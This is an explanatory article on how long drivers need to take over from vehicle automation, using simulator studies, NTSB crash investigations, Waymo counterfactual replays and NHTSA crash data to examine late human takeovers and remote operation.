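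Response times from ordinary driving usually underestimate how long a person needs to take over from automation. Unlike someone who is already driving, that person may not have their hands on the wheel, a foot near the pedals or a recent impression of the traffic.

### The stages of a takeover

A takeover has six stages, which partly overlap:

- Noticing: the person hears a tone or feels a vibration, or realises without any signal that something is wrong.
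- Looking up: their eyes leave the phone or screen and find the road.
- Understanding: they work out what is around the car and what will happen next. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a British report on automated lane keeping, divides this stage into perceiving the surroundings, comprehending them and projecting them forward.
- Getting into position: they put down whatever they are holding and move their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals.
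- Choosing: they decide whether to brake, steer or do both.
- Acting: they press the pedal or turn the wheel hard enough to change the car's path.

People often touch the controls well before they are really driving. In simulator tests with a time budget of 5 seconds, drivers first looked at the road after about 0.7 seconds and touched the wheel after about 1.5. With 7 seconds, these times rose to 0.9 and 1.8 seconds. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) tested the same two budgets and found that drivers began braking deliberately after 2.06 and 3.10 seconds. They counted an input as deliberate only if it turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal through 10 per cent of its travel, because smaller movements only steady the car.

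*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, also measures takeover time up to the first conscious steering or braking. It cites research in which the time people took to get their hands and feet ready hardly varied between situations. People therefore probably spend the extra time in a difficult situation understanding it and choosing a response.

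Visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to fully understand the traffic around them again, so many brake or steer before they do and can make the wrong choice even when they act deliberately.

### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) has the largest set of measurements. It combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which gave 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, the latter from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In urgent situations, where a collision was at most 8 seconds away or drivers were told to react as fast as possible, the mean was 2.25 seconds.

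Individual drivers vary more than these group averages do. Most respond fairly close to the average, but a few take far longer. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers with no other task needed an average of 3.52 seconds to take over in dense simulated traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail on the slow side, about 1 driver in 20 would need more than 5.7 seconds and 1 in 100 more than 7.1 seconds.

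The averages also leave out participants who never reacted before the simulated crash, because they had no takeover time to record, so the true mean is probably higher. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people in a simulator know that a crash can't hurt them. Zhang and colleagues warn that their analysis can't be used to estimate crash risk or set a safe time budget.

Takeovers in real cars can be faster. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The overall average was 1.14 seconds, and each manufacturer's average fell between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. The drivers were probably test staff who were watching the road, so these times better indicate how quickly a safety driver would take over than how quickly a car owner looking at a phone would.

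People also take longer when nothing is urgent. EE World describes an experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton in which 26 people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over at a simulated 70 mph (113 km/h) with no hazard ahead. Someone who took 25 seconds could probably have responded sooner. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a driver's ability to take over quickly from their motivation to do so, and note that people with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seating position first.

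### Short and long time budgets

Gold's team tested 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that reproduced motorway driving at 120 km/h (75 mph). The researchers told them that the automation was flawless and needed no watching, and gave them a visual task on a tablet or a fixed screen. A vehicle ahead then swerved into the next lane and revealed a crash blocking the road. At the same moment, a tone and a dashboard symbol signalled the driver to take over, either 5 or 7 seconds before the car would have hit the crash. A smaller group drove the same route manually.

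| | 5 s budget | 7 s budget |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed after takeover | 15 | 13 |
| First deliberate braking, mean (standard deviation) | 2.06 s (0.34 s) | 3.10 s (0.66 s) |
| First deliberate steering, mean (standard deviation) | 2.27 s (0.66 s) | 3.65 s (1.33 s) |
| Hardest acceleration, average after takeover | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Hardest acceleration, average in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

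Drivers with 7 seconds to take over braked about one second later than those with 5 seconds, so they gained only about one second for the manoeuvre. The drivers with 5 seconds generally drove worse, and three of them stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lane, so a vehicle in the blind spot could have led to a second crash. The groups were small, and the difference in acceleration between them could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for a difference between taking over and driving manually.

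Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, also found that drivers handled conflicts more safely when the take-over request came earlier.

City conflicts usually leave less than 5 seconds. Zhang and colleagues quote an earlier review of 25 studies, which listed the average takeover time for the most common budgets. The last column shows the time that remained:

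| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

A car at 35 mph (56 km/h) can stop short of a fixed obstacle if it starts braking at 8 m/s² when the obstacle is 1 second away. On these averages, a driver with a 3-second budget would have 0.9 seconds to spare, but only if they braked at full force as soon as they pressed the pedal. A driver who was a second slower than average would not stop in time.

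Some people fail to take over safely with 2 seconds' warning, even when they only have to follow a marked lane. In a simulator experiment with 27 people, the car announced "Emergency, automation off" at 45 mph (72 km/h) and handed back control 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a curve with a closed lane. The participants had no other task, and most were watching the road. All 18 who had 5 or 8 seconds stayed between the traffic cones, but three of the nine who had 2 seconds did not. With only nine people, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 70 per cent. Responding to a red-light runner is harder because the driver has to judge where another vehicle is going. Beukel and Voort (2013) tested sudden takeovers in simulated congestion, which is closer to city driving, and found that drivers with more time avoided more collisions.

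Two recent experiments don't show how a person responds when a van runs a red light two seconds away. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) used a simulated city with heavy traffic and a speed of 70 km/h (43 mph), and gave drivers 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over. When the time ran out, the car couldn't continue, but there was no hazard to avoid. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a study at Delft University of Technology, compared three levels of traffic and three tasks, but on a motorway at 100 km/h (62 mph) and with 7 seconds before a collision.

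### Tasks, traffic, alarms and practice

Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages to separate the effects of different conditions. The baseline is an urgent takeover from Level 3 automation or higher, with an audible request, while the driver does a visual task without holding anything and has no other traffic to consider. Each of the other rows changes one condition:

| Condition | Estimated average takeover time |
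|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
| Level 2 assistance | 1.62 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Device in the hand | 2.71 s |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s |
| No sound in the request | 2.66 s |
| Vibration added to the request | 1.80 s |
| Little urgency | 3.43 s |

The effects multiply in this model, so a driver holding a phone in city traffic would need about 3.3 seconds to take over. A car at 35 mph covers 51 m in that time. In experiments that compared the same task directly, a handheld device added 1.33 seconds to the takeover time, while a visual task on a fixed screen added 0.29 seconds. One reason is that moving the arms from a device to the steering wheel can take longer than noticing and understanding the request.

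Sounds and vibrations work much better than a light or message alone, because a driver who is looking elsewhere can still notice them. In the few studies that compared them directly, each shortened the takeover by 1.41 seconds relative to a purely visual request. In NHTSA's test-track studies of prototype Level 2 and Level 3 cars, the most effective requests also included a non-visual signal.

The effect of traffic is less certain. Zhang and colleagues found that traffic added about half a second to takeover time, probably because drivers had more to check. In the experiment with young drivers, average takeover time rose from 2.58 seconds in light traffic to 3.32 in medium and 3.52 in dense traffic. But *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that takeovers became about 11 per cent faster with each step up in traffic volume.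 People may watch the road more closely when it is busy, or researchers may build more urgent emergencies into their busy scenarios. Either would shorten the measured time even though the traffic was no easier to understand.

Practice makes takeovers much faster. Drivers were about 1 second faster the second time they took over in the same experiment, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Most of the studies tested each person several times, so their averages partly describe people who had just practiced. A car owner may go months without an emergency, then have to take over with no recent practice and only one attempt.

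### Failures without a takeover request

A Level 2 system can miss a hazard completely and give no alert, so the supervising driver has to notice the failure alone. In direct comparisons in Zhang's analysis, drivers took control 0.58 seconds faster with a request than without one. The raw average was shorter without a request, at 2.40 seconds compared with 2.75, probably because experiments without requests more often involved Level 2 assistance, where people were supposed to be watching, and gave drivers less time.

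Most of these experiments start timing when a hazard appears, such as a braking car. The automation's failure to brake may be harder to spot, because for a while a car that is about to brake behaves like one that isn't. Suppose a Level 2 car is approaching a stopped vehicle at 35 mph. To stop at its usual, comfortable 2.5 m/s², it must start braking 49 m away. If it doesn't, the driver might wait 1 second to be sure and take another second to move a foot to the brake. The car is then less than 18 m from the vehicle and needs 6.9 m/s² to stop, which is close to an emergency stop. If the driver waited another half second, it would need 12.4 m/s², more than the tyres can provide.

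Trusting the automation makes people slower to take over, even when they are looking at the hazard. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes a test-track study in which people supervised highly reliable driving assistance until it failed to respond to a stationary car or a bag in the lane. Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it. These drivers had expected the car to act. They crashed even though reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits. People who have used such a system for months without trouble may trust it more than people who have used it for half an hour.

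A supervising driver who braked as soon as braking looked necessary, as an ordinary driver does, would override the system at almost every queue. The supervisor therefore has to give the system a chance to brake first, and that wait uses up part of the time budget for taking over.

### What driver monitoring missed

Carmakers use driver monitoring to check that the person is still supervising. Usually, a camera films the driver's face, and software estimates where the eyes are pointing and sounds an alert if they stay off the road too long. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in which this monitoring did not keep the driver's attention on the road. Both involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. Both happened at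 night on highways, at speeds far higher than in city traffic.

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in San Antonio, Texas, when the car ahead quickly changed lane to avoid a stationary Honda. The Mach-E hit the Honda and killed its driver. The layout and speed were close to those in Gold's experiment, but the Mach-E driver got no takeover request 5 or 7 seconds before impact. He or she had been looking repeatedly at the car's central screen. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E drove at 72 mph (117 km/h) through a roadworks zone with a 45 mph limit and hit two stopped cars, killing their drivers. Neither Mach-E recorded any braking or steering by the driver or the system before the impacts.

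In San Antonio, a brief glance at the road reset the alert timer, so a driver could look away for most of the trip without an alert. If the alert came after 5 seconds, for example, a driver could keep alternating between 4 seconds looking at the screen and half a second looking at the road, with their eyes off the road almost 90 per cent of the time. Half a second is barely enough time to find the road, and far too little to work out what the traffic is doing. The NTSB recommends assessing the pattern of glances over a longer period, which would detect this behaviour.

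In the Philadelphia crash, the driver-monitoring software could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. NTSB concluded that the driver was probably using her phone and that this limitation would have let her do so without an alert. She was also impaired and speeding, so better monitoring might not have prevented the crash. In San Antonio, the Ford driver's main failures were distraction and overreliance on the automation, so a stricter timer would have been more likely to prevent that crash.

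The US has no performance standard for driver monitoring, and the NTSB urgently wants one. The European New Car Assessment Programme and IIHS already use stricter tests. But even perfect gaze tracking would not have flagged the 21 test-track drivers who looked at the obstacle and waited.

A more recent crash raises a similar question, but the evidence is much weaker. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla entered closed lanes on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and struck a patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Cones, flares and flashing emergency lights marked the scene. Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* (2026) reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on. He had a reason to blame the car, and Digital Trends reports that investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was active at impact.

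If his account is true, the monitoring failed to wake him or to end the trip safely. Since 2024, Tesla has monitored drivers mainly with a cabin camera. Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not work when the lighting is poor, when something covers the lens, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Nothing published about Fairfield shows whether any of these conditions applied. Takeover experiments are of little help in understanding how a sleeping driver would respond. In the few that tested closed eyes, having them closed beforehand added an average of 1.19 seconds to the takeover time, but those participants were awake enough to respond to a request.

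### The ten-second rule and the red-light runner

On motorways, UN Regulation 157 gives a driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car may begin to bring itself to a stop. The car may begin sooner only if it has a severe fault. The system has to keep driving until the driver responds.

Ten seconds fits the research reasonably well. Zhang and colleagues cite one review that judged a time budget under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and another that considered 10 seconds adequate. Liang and colleagues conclude that results improve as the budget rises above the time a driver needs but worsen when it becomes unnecessarily long, and an early request may seem like a false alarm. They propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer, so someone watching the road would get a later request than someone holding a tablet.

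An automated car cannot give its driver ten seconds' warning of a red-light runner. Ten seconds before a collision, a crossing car travelling at 45 mph is about 200 m away. Its signal would usually still be green, assuming a yellow light of about 4 seconds, because 94 per cent of violations in the study of junctions with red-light cameras came within two seconds of the light turning red.

The earlier stopping example, with the automated car at 35 mph and the crossing car at 45 mph, shows how early a person taking over would have to respond:

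| Who responds | Delay before braking | Latest time to collision | Distance of the crossing car | Braking that would still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.3 s | 1.3 s | 26 m | 7.9 m/s² |
| Person, average of takeovers in real cars | 1.1 s | 2.1 s | 43 m | 4.7 m/s² |
| Person, average of urgent takeovers in studies | 2.3 s | 3.2 s | 65 m | 3.1 m/s² |
| Person holding a phone in traffic | 3.3 s | 4.2 s | 85 m | 2.4 m/s² |

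In the last two rows, the crossing driver could still stop with ordinary braking, so almost nothing would alert the person in the automated car. By the time the violation was obvious, only the software and perhaps an attentive safety driver could stop the car before the collision point. A slower person might reduce the impact speed if the brakes came on before the cars collided.

A Level 3 or Level 4 system therefore has to handle a red-light runner by itself. With Level 2 assistance, the driver remains responsible and may have a second or two to respond, so their best chance is to complete most of the stages of a takeover before the conflict begins. A driver who checks the cross traffic on the approach and keeps a foot over the brake has already looked up, understood the scene and got into position. Even in the half second that drivers gained by anticipating a takeover request, a car at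 35 mph travels about 8 m.

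## What happens when a person takes over in the last seconds before an impact?

The software has often begun to brake or steer by the time a person reaches for the controls, as it had in Mountain View in 2016. Taking over can cancel that manoeuvre, and the person then has to make a better one in the time left. A late takeover may prevent the collision, make it less severe, change nothing or make it worse.

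### What a takeover cancels

How a person takes control depends on the vehicle. In Tempe in 2018, the safety driver disengaged Uber's system by turning the steering wheel. In *Do you trust me?* (2023), a test-track study by Virginia Tech and Ford, drivers could cancel automated driving with the brake pedal or a button. An automated shuttle in Las Vegas had neither a steering wheel nor pedals, so its attendant needed a hand-held controller to drive it.

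Engineers also have to decide how hard a driver must steer before the car treats it as a takeover. *Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance* describes a research car that let the driver override an automatic swerve only when the driver's opposing steering passed a set threshold. A startled driver who grips the wheel may cancel a good swerve by accident if the threshold is low, while a high threshold may make it hard for a driver to stop the car from swerving into oncoming traffic.

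If turning the wheel also ends the software's braking, the car stops slowing down until the driver presses the pedal. For a car travelling at speed *v*₁ at the moment of takeover, with nobody braking for *g* seconds:

extra stopping distance = *v*₁ × *g*

Suppose an automated car at 35 mph (56 km/h) detects a stationary obstacle 20 m ahead. The software responds after 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², which is just enough to stop in time. After half a second of braking, when the car is moving at 26 mph and is 8.5 m from the obstacle, the driver takes over.

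| After the takeover | Distance needed to stop | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| No takeover: the software keeps braking at 8 m/s² | 20 m | 0 |
| The driver brakes at once, at 6 m/s² | 23 m | 13 mph |
| The driver brakes after 0.5 s, at 8 m/s² | 26 m | 22 mph |
| The driver brakes after 0.5 s, at 6 m/s² | 29 m | 23 mph |

Half a second is a fairly short gap between steering and braking, because the driver may have to move a foot to the pedal first. In Tempe, the safety driver pressed the brake about 0.7 seconds after turning the wheel.

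A car could avoid a gap in braking by continuing the software's braking until the driver brakes harder or presses the accelerator. This would protect a driver who grabs the wheel before using the pedals. It would help less if the driver wants to steer round the obstacle, because hard braking uses tyre grip that the swerve needs.

### Emergency braking as a backup

Many cars also have automatic emergency braking, which acts when a collision is close. *Assessment in Specific SAE Level 2-equipped Vehicle Crash-imminent Scenarios* (Kefauver, 2026) reports NHTSA-funded tests of how it works with Level 2 assistance. In one scenario, a vehicle ahead changed lane and revealed another vehicle in the test car's path. One car barely slowed under Level 2 assistance, at an average of 0.07 g (0.7 m/s²), then warned the driver and braked at 0.84 g. Another slowed at 0.32 g under Level 2 assistance, then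 at 0.64 g when its emergency braking started. A driver who cancelled the assistance early without braking would therefore lose much more braking in the second car than in the first.

In every car tested, emergency braking worked only if the time to collision (TTC) was above about 1.7 seconds when the hidden vehicle came into full view. At 45 mph (72 km/h), one car braked at a TTC of 1.74 seconds but not at 1.48 seconds.

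Even when emergency braking activated at 45 mph, it began only 0.7 to 1 second before impact. With 0.7 seconds left, a car at that speed is 14 m from a stationary vehicle. If it brakes at 0.84 g, it would hit the vehicle at about 29 mph (47 km/h). A driver who braked just as hard one second earlier would stop almost 10 m short of the vehicle.

Kefauver's results don't show whether emergency braking stays available after the driver cancels Level 2 assistance. Manufacturers combine the two systems in different ways, so the answer for one model may not hold for another.

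### Drivers who interrupt an automatic manoeuvre

*Do you trust me?* tested how often people take over while the car is already avoiding a danger. It put 36 people aged 30 to 75 in a Ford that appeared to drive itself at Level 3, although an experimenter in the back seat was driving it with a second set of controls. After about two hours on public roads, they moved to a test track. There, in a test at 45 mph, a vehicle ahead revealed a cardboard box in the lane, and the car either stopped or steered round it. Of the 34 people whose video the researchers could analyse, only two intervened, and both braked safely.

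The manoeuvres were gentle, at about 0.3 g, roughly the braking that traffic engineers assume for an ordinary stop at a yellow light. The participants also knew that someone with spare controls was sitting behind them, which may have made them more willing to let the car carry on. Because only 34 people took part, the true rate of intervention could be as high as 20 per cent even under these conditions.

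Simulator studies have found more interventions. *Do you trust me?* cites a study by Becker and colleagues (2022) in which drivers intervened in 16 to 26 per cent of cases when the car braked hard for a vehicle cutting in. These interventions sometimes caused a collision. In a study by Karakaya and Bengler (2021), more than half of the drivers intervened while the car was bringing itself to a safe state. Roche and colleagues (2022) required drivers to take over during an urgent automatic lane change, and many left the lane or hit the obstacle. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so these rates may not apply on a real road.

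The timing of an intervention matters most during a swerve. In another simulator study, *Driver Interventions during Emergency Manoeuvres by Level-3 Automated Vehicles (Second Report)* (Homma, Kuriyama and Kodaka, 2023), many drivers intervened while the car was steering round a hazard. Those who intervened when the sideways force was particularly high tended to increase the risk.

The earlier example of a 2.3 m swerve shows why. Halfway through, after 0.68 seconds, the car has moved 1.15 m and is travelling sideways at 3.4 m/s. The software would then steer the other way to straighten the car. If the driver takes over at that moment and holds the wheel straight for half a second, the car drifts another 1.7 m before the correction begins, and a further 1.15 m during it. The car ends up 4 m to the side, more than the width of a lane.

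Drivers may also resist the swerve without meaning to take over. In *Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention*, Fricke, Schieben and colleagues (2015) presented 40 people in a simulator with a collision they could not avoid. The first time the car steered by itself, most of them held the wheel tightly or steered against the car's movement.

One remedy is to disconnect the steering wheel briefly while the car swerves. This is possible in a steer-by-wire car, where electronics carry the driver's steering commands to the wheels. *Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance* tested this on a track with 45 people, comparing it with automatic steering that the driver could feel and resist, and with manual driving. Disconnecting the steering wheel made the car better at avoiding a real obstacle, but drivers were then less able to correct a swerve triggered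 by a false alarm.

The better design depends partly on how common false alarms are. Suppose disconnecting the wheel prevents *G* extra collisions per real emergency and causes *L* extra collisions per false alarm, and that the collisions are equally severe. It then reduces collisions overall if the share of swerves that are false alarms is below:

*G*/(*G* + *L*)

If it prevents 20 more collisions in every 100 real emergencies and causes 5 more in every 100 false alarms, it prevents more collisions than it causes as long as fewer than 80 per cent of alarms are false. A car that swerves into oncoming traffic by mistake could do far more harm, which would lower that limit.

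The driver also has to get control back afterwards. Researchers at Bundeswehr University Munich point out that if the driver has turned the disconnected steering wheel during the swerve, its position no longer matches the direction of the road wheels. Reconnecting it at once could send the car in an unintended direction.

### Replaying a takeover

To find out whether a takeover helped, engineers have to estimate what the software would have done without it. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, did this for Waymo's test driving around Phoenix in 2019, using counterfactual simulation:

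- Starting point: the simulation takes the car's position, speed, acceleration and sensor recordings from just before the takeover.
- Software: the version that was running in the car that day drives the simulated car for the next few seconds.
- Overlap: engineers check whether the simulated car ever occupies the same space as another road user on that person's recorded path.
- Human response: if it does, a model of how people avoid collisions replaces the recorded path, because a real person might have braked or swerved.
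- Severity: if there is still contact, engineers estimate the risk of injury from the impact speed, the angle and what the car hit.

The human-response step prevents many simulated crashes that probably would not have happened on the road. For example, the software may be slowing for a pedestrian near a crossing when the test driver decides that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and drives on. The driver behind never needs to slow down. In a replay with the software still in control, the simulated car slows and the car behind, which repeats its recorded motion, hits it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

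However, the replay's result then depends on the model. In the earlier example of an emergency stop, a driver following at 30 mph (48 km/h) who took 1.5 seconds to respond needed a gap of about 24 m. A driver who took 1 second would need only 17 m. With a real gap of 20 m, the assumed response time determines whether the replay ends in a crash. Waymo's models gave a single response for each situation. Schwall and colleagues suggest that assigning probabilities to a range of responses could improve them.

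Waymo used closed-course tests to confirm that its simulation represented its car's performance accurately, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Such tests can confirm how hard the car brakes, but they are less useful for predicting what another driver would have done.

### Collisions that test drivers prevented or softened

Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles with a test driver in 2019, and another 65,000 miles without a driver up to September 2020. They were involved in 20 real contacts, some as minor as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. In 27 other cases, the test driver took over and there was no contact, but a simulation predicted one if the software had stayed in control. These 27 cases are the best available evidence that late takeovers can prevent collisions.

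The study also contains evidence of softened impacts. Two of the 20 real contacts happened after a takeover and would have been moderately more severe without it, according to the simulation. Schwall's team counted these two by their simulated outcomes, which gives the following totals:

| Type of contact | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
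| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist moves into the car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Test drivers seem to have prevented most collisions with crossing or turning vehicles but few rear-end collisions. A person watching the road can often see a vehicle approaching from the side and act, but can usually do nothing useful when someone drives into the back of the car while it waits at a light. In the one real collision in the crossing group, a driver ran a red light at 36 mph (58 km/h), well after it had changed, and hit a Waymo that had a green light.

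In four of the simulated collisions, a driver tried to pass the Waymo on the right while it was slowing to turn right. The test driver had taken over each time on the road, but in the simulation the software continued the turn. In another replay, a tractor-trailer ran a stop sign. The software predicted this and braked as hard as it could, but the car had slowed only from 44 to 31 mph by impact.

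The head-on case depends more on assumptions. A driver was heading towards the Waymo on the wrong side of the road at night. In the replay, the software stopped the car in its lane, and the other driver hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that this driver was impaired or exhausted and would not have reacted. If that is right, only leaving the lane could have prevented the collision. If the driver would have swerved at the last moment, there would have been no collision even without the takeover.

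More than 99.9 per cent of disengagements would have led to no contact even without a takeover, so there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles on average. Most had nothing to do with safety. But the test driver could have made a mistake during any of them, and the study does not count takeovers that caused a contact the software would have avoided.

The results don't apply to ordinary car owners. Waymo chose test drivers with good records, trained them in defensive driving, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. Their only job was to watch the road and the software. The software dates from 2019. The human-response models are Waymo's own, so outsiders can't check the 27 cases. Waymo's later simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler did not examine late takeovers.

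### The shuttle in Las Vegas

On 8 November 2017, a small automated shuttle began carrying passengers in downtown Las Vegas. About noon that day, it approached a truck that was reversing into an alley. NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* reports that the shuttle's sensors detected the truck at 45 m and that the shuttle began to slow at 30 m. Its software would stop it 3 m from any obstacle.

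The attendant pressed an emergency stop button when the shuttle was 3.1 m from the truck and moving at about half a mile an hour. The button turned off the motor and applied the brakes, but the shuttle had only about 10 cm left to travel anyway. The attendant and passengers waved at the truck driver, who was looking away at a pedestrian in the alley. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's front tyre hit it, but nobody was hurt.

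The attendant's intervention therefore changed almost nothing. A different action might have helped, because eleven seconds is longer than most people in takeover experiments needed. The attendant could have sounded the horn or driven the shuttle out of the way, but both required the hand-held controller, which was in a closed compartment at one end of the cabin. He told investigators that he had considered switching to manual mode but had very little time, and that the mode was not meant for emergencies.

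The NTSB identified the probable cause as the truck driver's reversing and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away. It named the attendant's lack of access to manual control as a contributing factor. Keolis, the shuttle's operator, later told attendants to take out the controller at the start of every trip.

However, a person with the controls at hand can't always prevent a crash. Espeland quotes a company's report of a crash in a car park, where an automated car stopped for a reversing vehicle. When that vehicle kept coming, the person in the automated car took over and reversed too, but the other vehicle still hit the front of the car. Reversing may have softened the impact slightly.

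### The motorcyclist in Mountain View

On the morning of 19 October 2018, a Waymo minivan was driving itself on El Camino Real in Mountain View. It was doing about 21 mph (34 km/h) in the second lane, according to the *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), a California DMV form that Waymo filled in. A truck was blocking two lanes, and a driver in the lane to the left of the minivan began to move over to avoid it.

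The test driver took control and steered right, into the third lane. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 mph (45 km/h) had just moved into that lane from behind the minivan to overtake it. The minivan's right rear corner and the motorcycle collided, and the motorcyclist went to hospital.

Waymo's chief executive wrote in *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) that the test driver had not seen the motorcyclist. He said the software had been tracking both vehicles and had correctly predicted what each would do. In simulation, it slowed the minivan and shifted it slightly within its lane, avoiding a collision. TechHQ's *Human crashes robot-driven car* objected that Waymo had released no data to support this.

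Part of Waymo's claim is convincing even without the data. The motorcyclist was passing in the third lane, and the minivan entered that lane only because the test driver steered into it. Had the minivan stayed in the second lane, this collision would almost certainly not have happened. It's harder to judge whether the minivan would also have avoided the car on its left, because that depends on how far the car had moved over and how its driver would have reacted, and the published accounts don't give the distances. A collision with that car at city speed might have been minor.

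The test driver didn't look over his shoulder, a common mistake that most drivers in Gold's experiment also made. He was trained in defensive driving and was watching the road, but he was looking at the car on his left. The software could monitor both sides at once, so by taking over he gave up its monitoring of the right-hand lane when he needed it.

### Remote operators and stuck cars

A remote operator can also turn a safe situation into a collision, though usually at very low speed. Tesla's reports to NHTSA include five robotaxi crashes with a remote operator in control. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the first three, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* adds two from August 2026:

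| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | Tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | Dumpster | 1 mph |

No impact was imminent when the remote operators took over in these cases. In Houston, the car had stopped at the end of a dead-end street, and in July 2025 the software was not moving the car forward. In the July 2025 and January 2026 cases, a safety monitor in the car had asked for help, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that neither car had passengers. The collisions are evidence about the risk of remote driving, but they don't show what would happen if a remote operator intervened two seconds before an impact.

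Remote driving adds a delay to the human response time. At 8 mph, a car travels 1.8 m in half a second. According to the NTSB, the maker of the Las Vegas shuttle could have controlled it from France but did not because the network delay made remote control unsafe.

Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it has not used remote driving. Its remote staff advise the software, which can reject their advice. The company has a tool for moving a stuck car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle, but said it had used this only in training.

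Crash reports include only the remote interventions that ended in a collision, so Electrek's observation that every reported intervention ended in one doesn't show how risky they are. Five collisions would be alarming in 50 interventions but not in 50,000, and Tesla doesn't publish how often its operators move a car without hitting something.

### What NHTSA's crash counts show

The same problem affects the largest set of US data on takeovers. Espeland sorted NHTSA's crashes by type and by who or what was in control at impact, which could come up to 30 seconds after the ADS was last engaged. The last row is calculated from the rounded percentages. The first and last columns each cover only half a year.

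| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety driver | 5% | 14% | 70% | 84% | 89% |
| Safety driver, ADS engaged | 57% | 66% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Safety driver, ADS disengaged intentionally | 28% | 13% | 6% | 4% | 3% |
| Safety driver, ADS not engaged | 11% | 8% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| All crashes | 65 | 148 | 295 | 495 | 434 |
| Crashes after an intentional disengagement | 18 | 19 | 18 | 20 | 13 |

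The share of crashes that followed an intentional disengagement fell from 28 to 3 per cent, but the number of such crashes hardly changed between 2022 and 2024. The share fell mainly because driverless cars were in far more crashes as companies expanded their services. Among crashes with a safety driver on board, about 29 per cent followed an intentional disengagement in 2021, 15 per cent in 2022 and roughly 30 per cent in 2025. These figures therefore don't show that safety drivers got better at taking over or took over less often.

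The types of crash differ more clearly. After a takeover, the automated car was much more likely to be the vehicle that did the hitting:

| | After an intentional disengagement | No safety driver | Safety driver, ADS engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car struck the other vehicle in a same-direction sideswipe | 8 of 24 | 8 of 242 | 1 of 30 |
| Automated car struck the other vehicle in a reversing crash | 2 of 8 | 5 of 168 | 1 of 19 |
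| Car hit a parked vehicle, out of all forward impacts with no other driver involved | 4 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 3 of 21 |

In sideswipes, the figure is 33 per cent after a takeover and 3 per cent for driverless cars. Even with only 24 cases, the gap is too large to be due to chance. The other two rows show a difference in the same direction but contain very few takeovers.

The cars in the two groups were in different situations before anyone touched the controls, so the tenfold difference doesn't show that taking over makes a car more likely to hit someone. Most of the driverless cars in sideswipes were stationary and so couldn't have sideswiped anyone. Safety drivers usually take over when the car is moving and something already looks wrong, so their crashes come from more dangerous situations.

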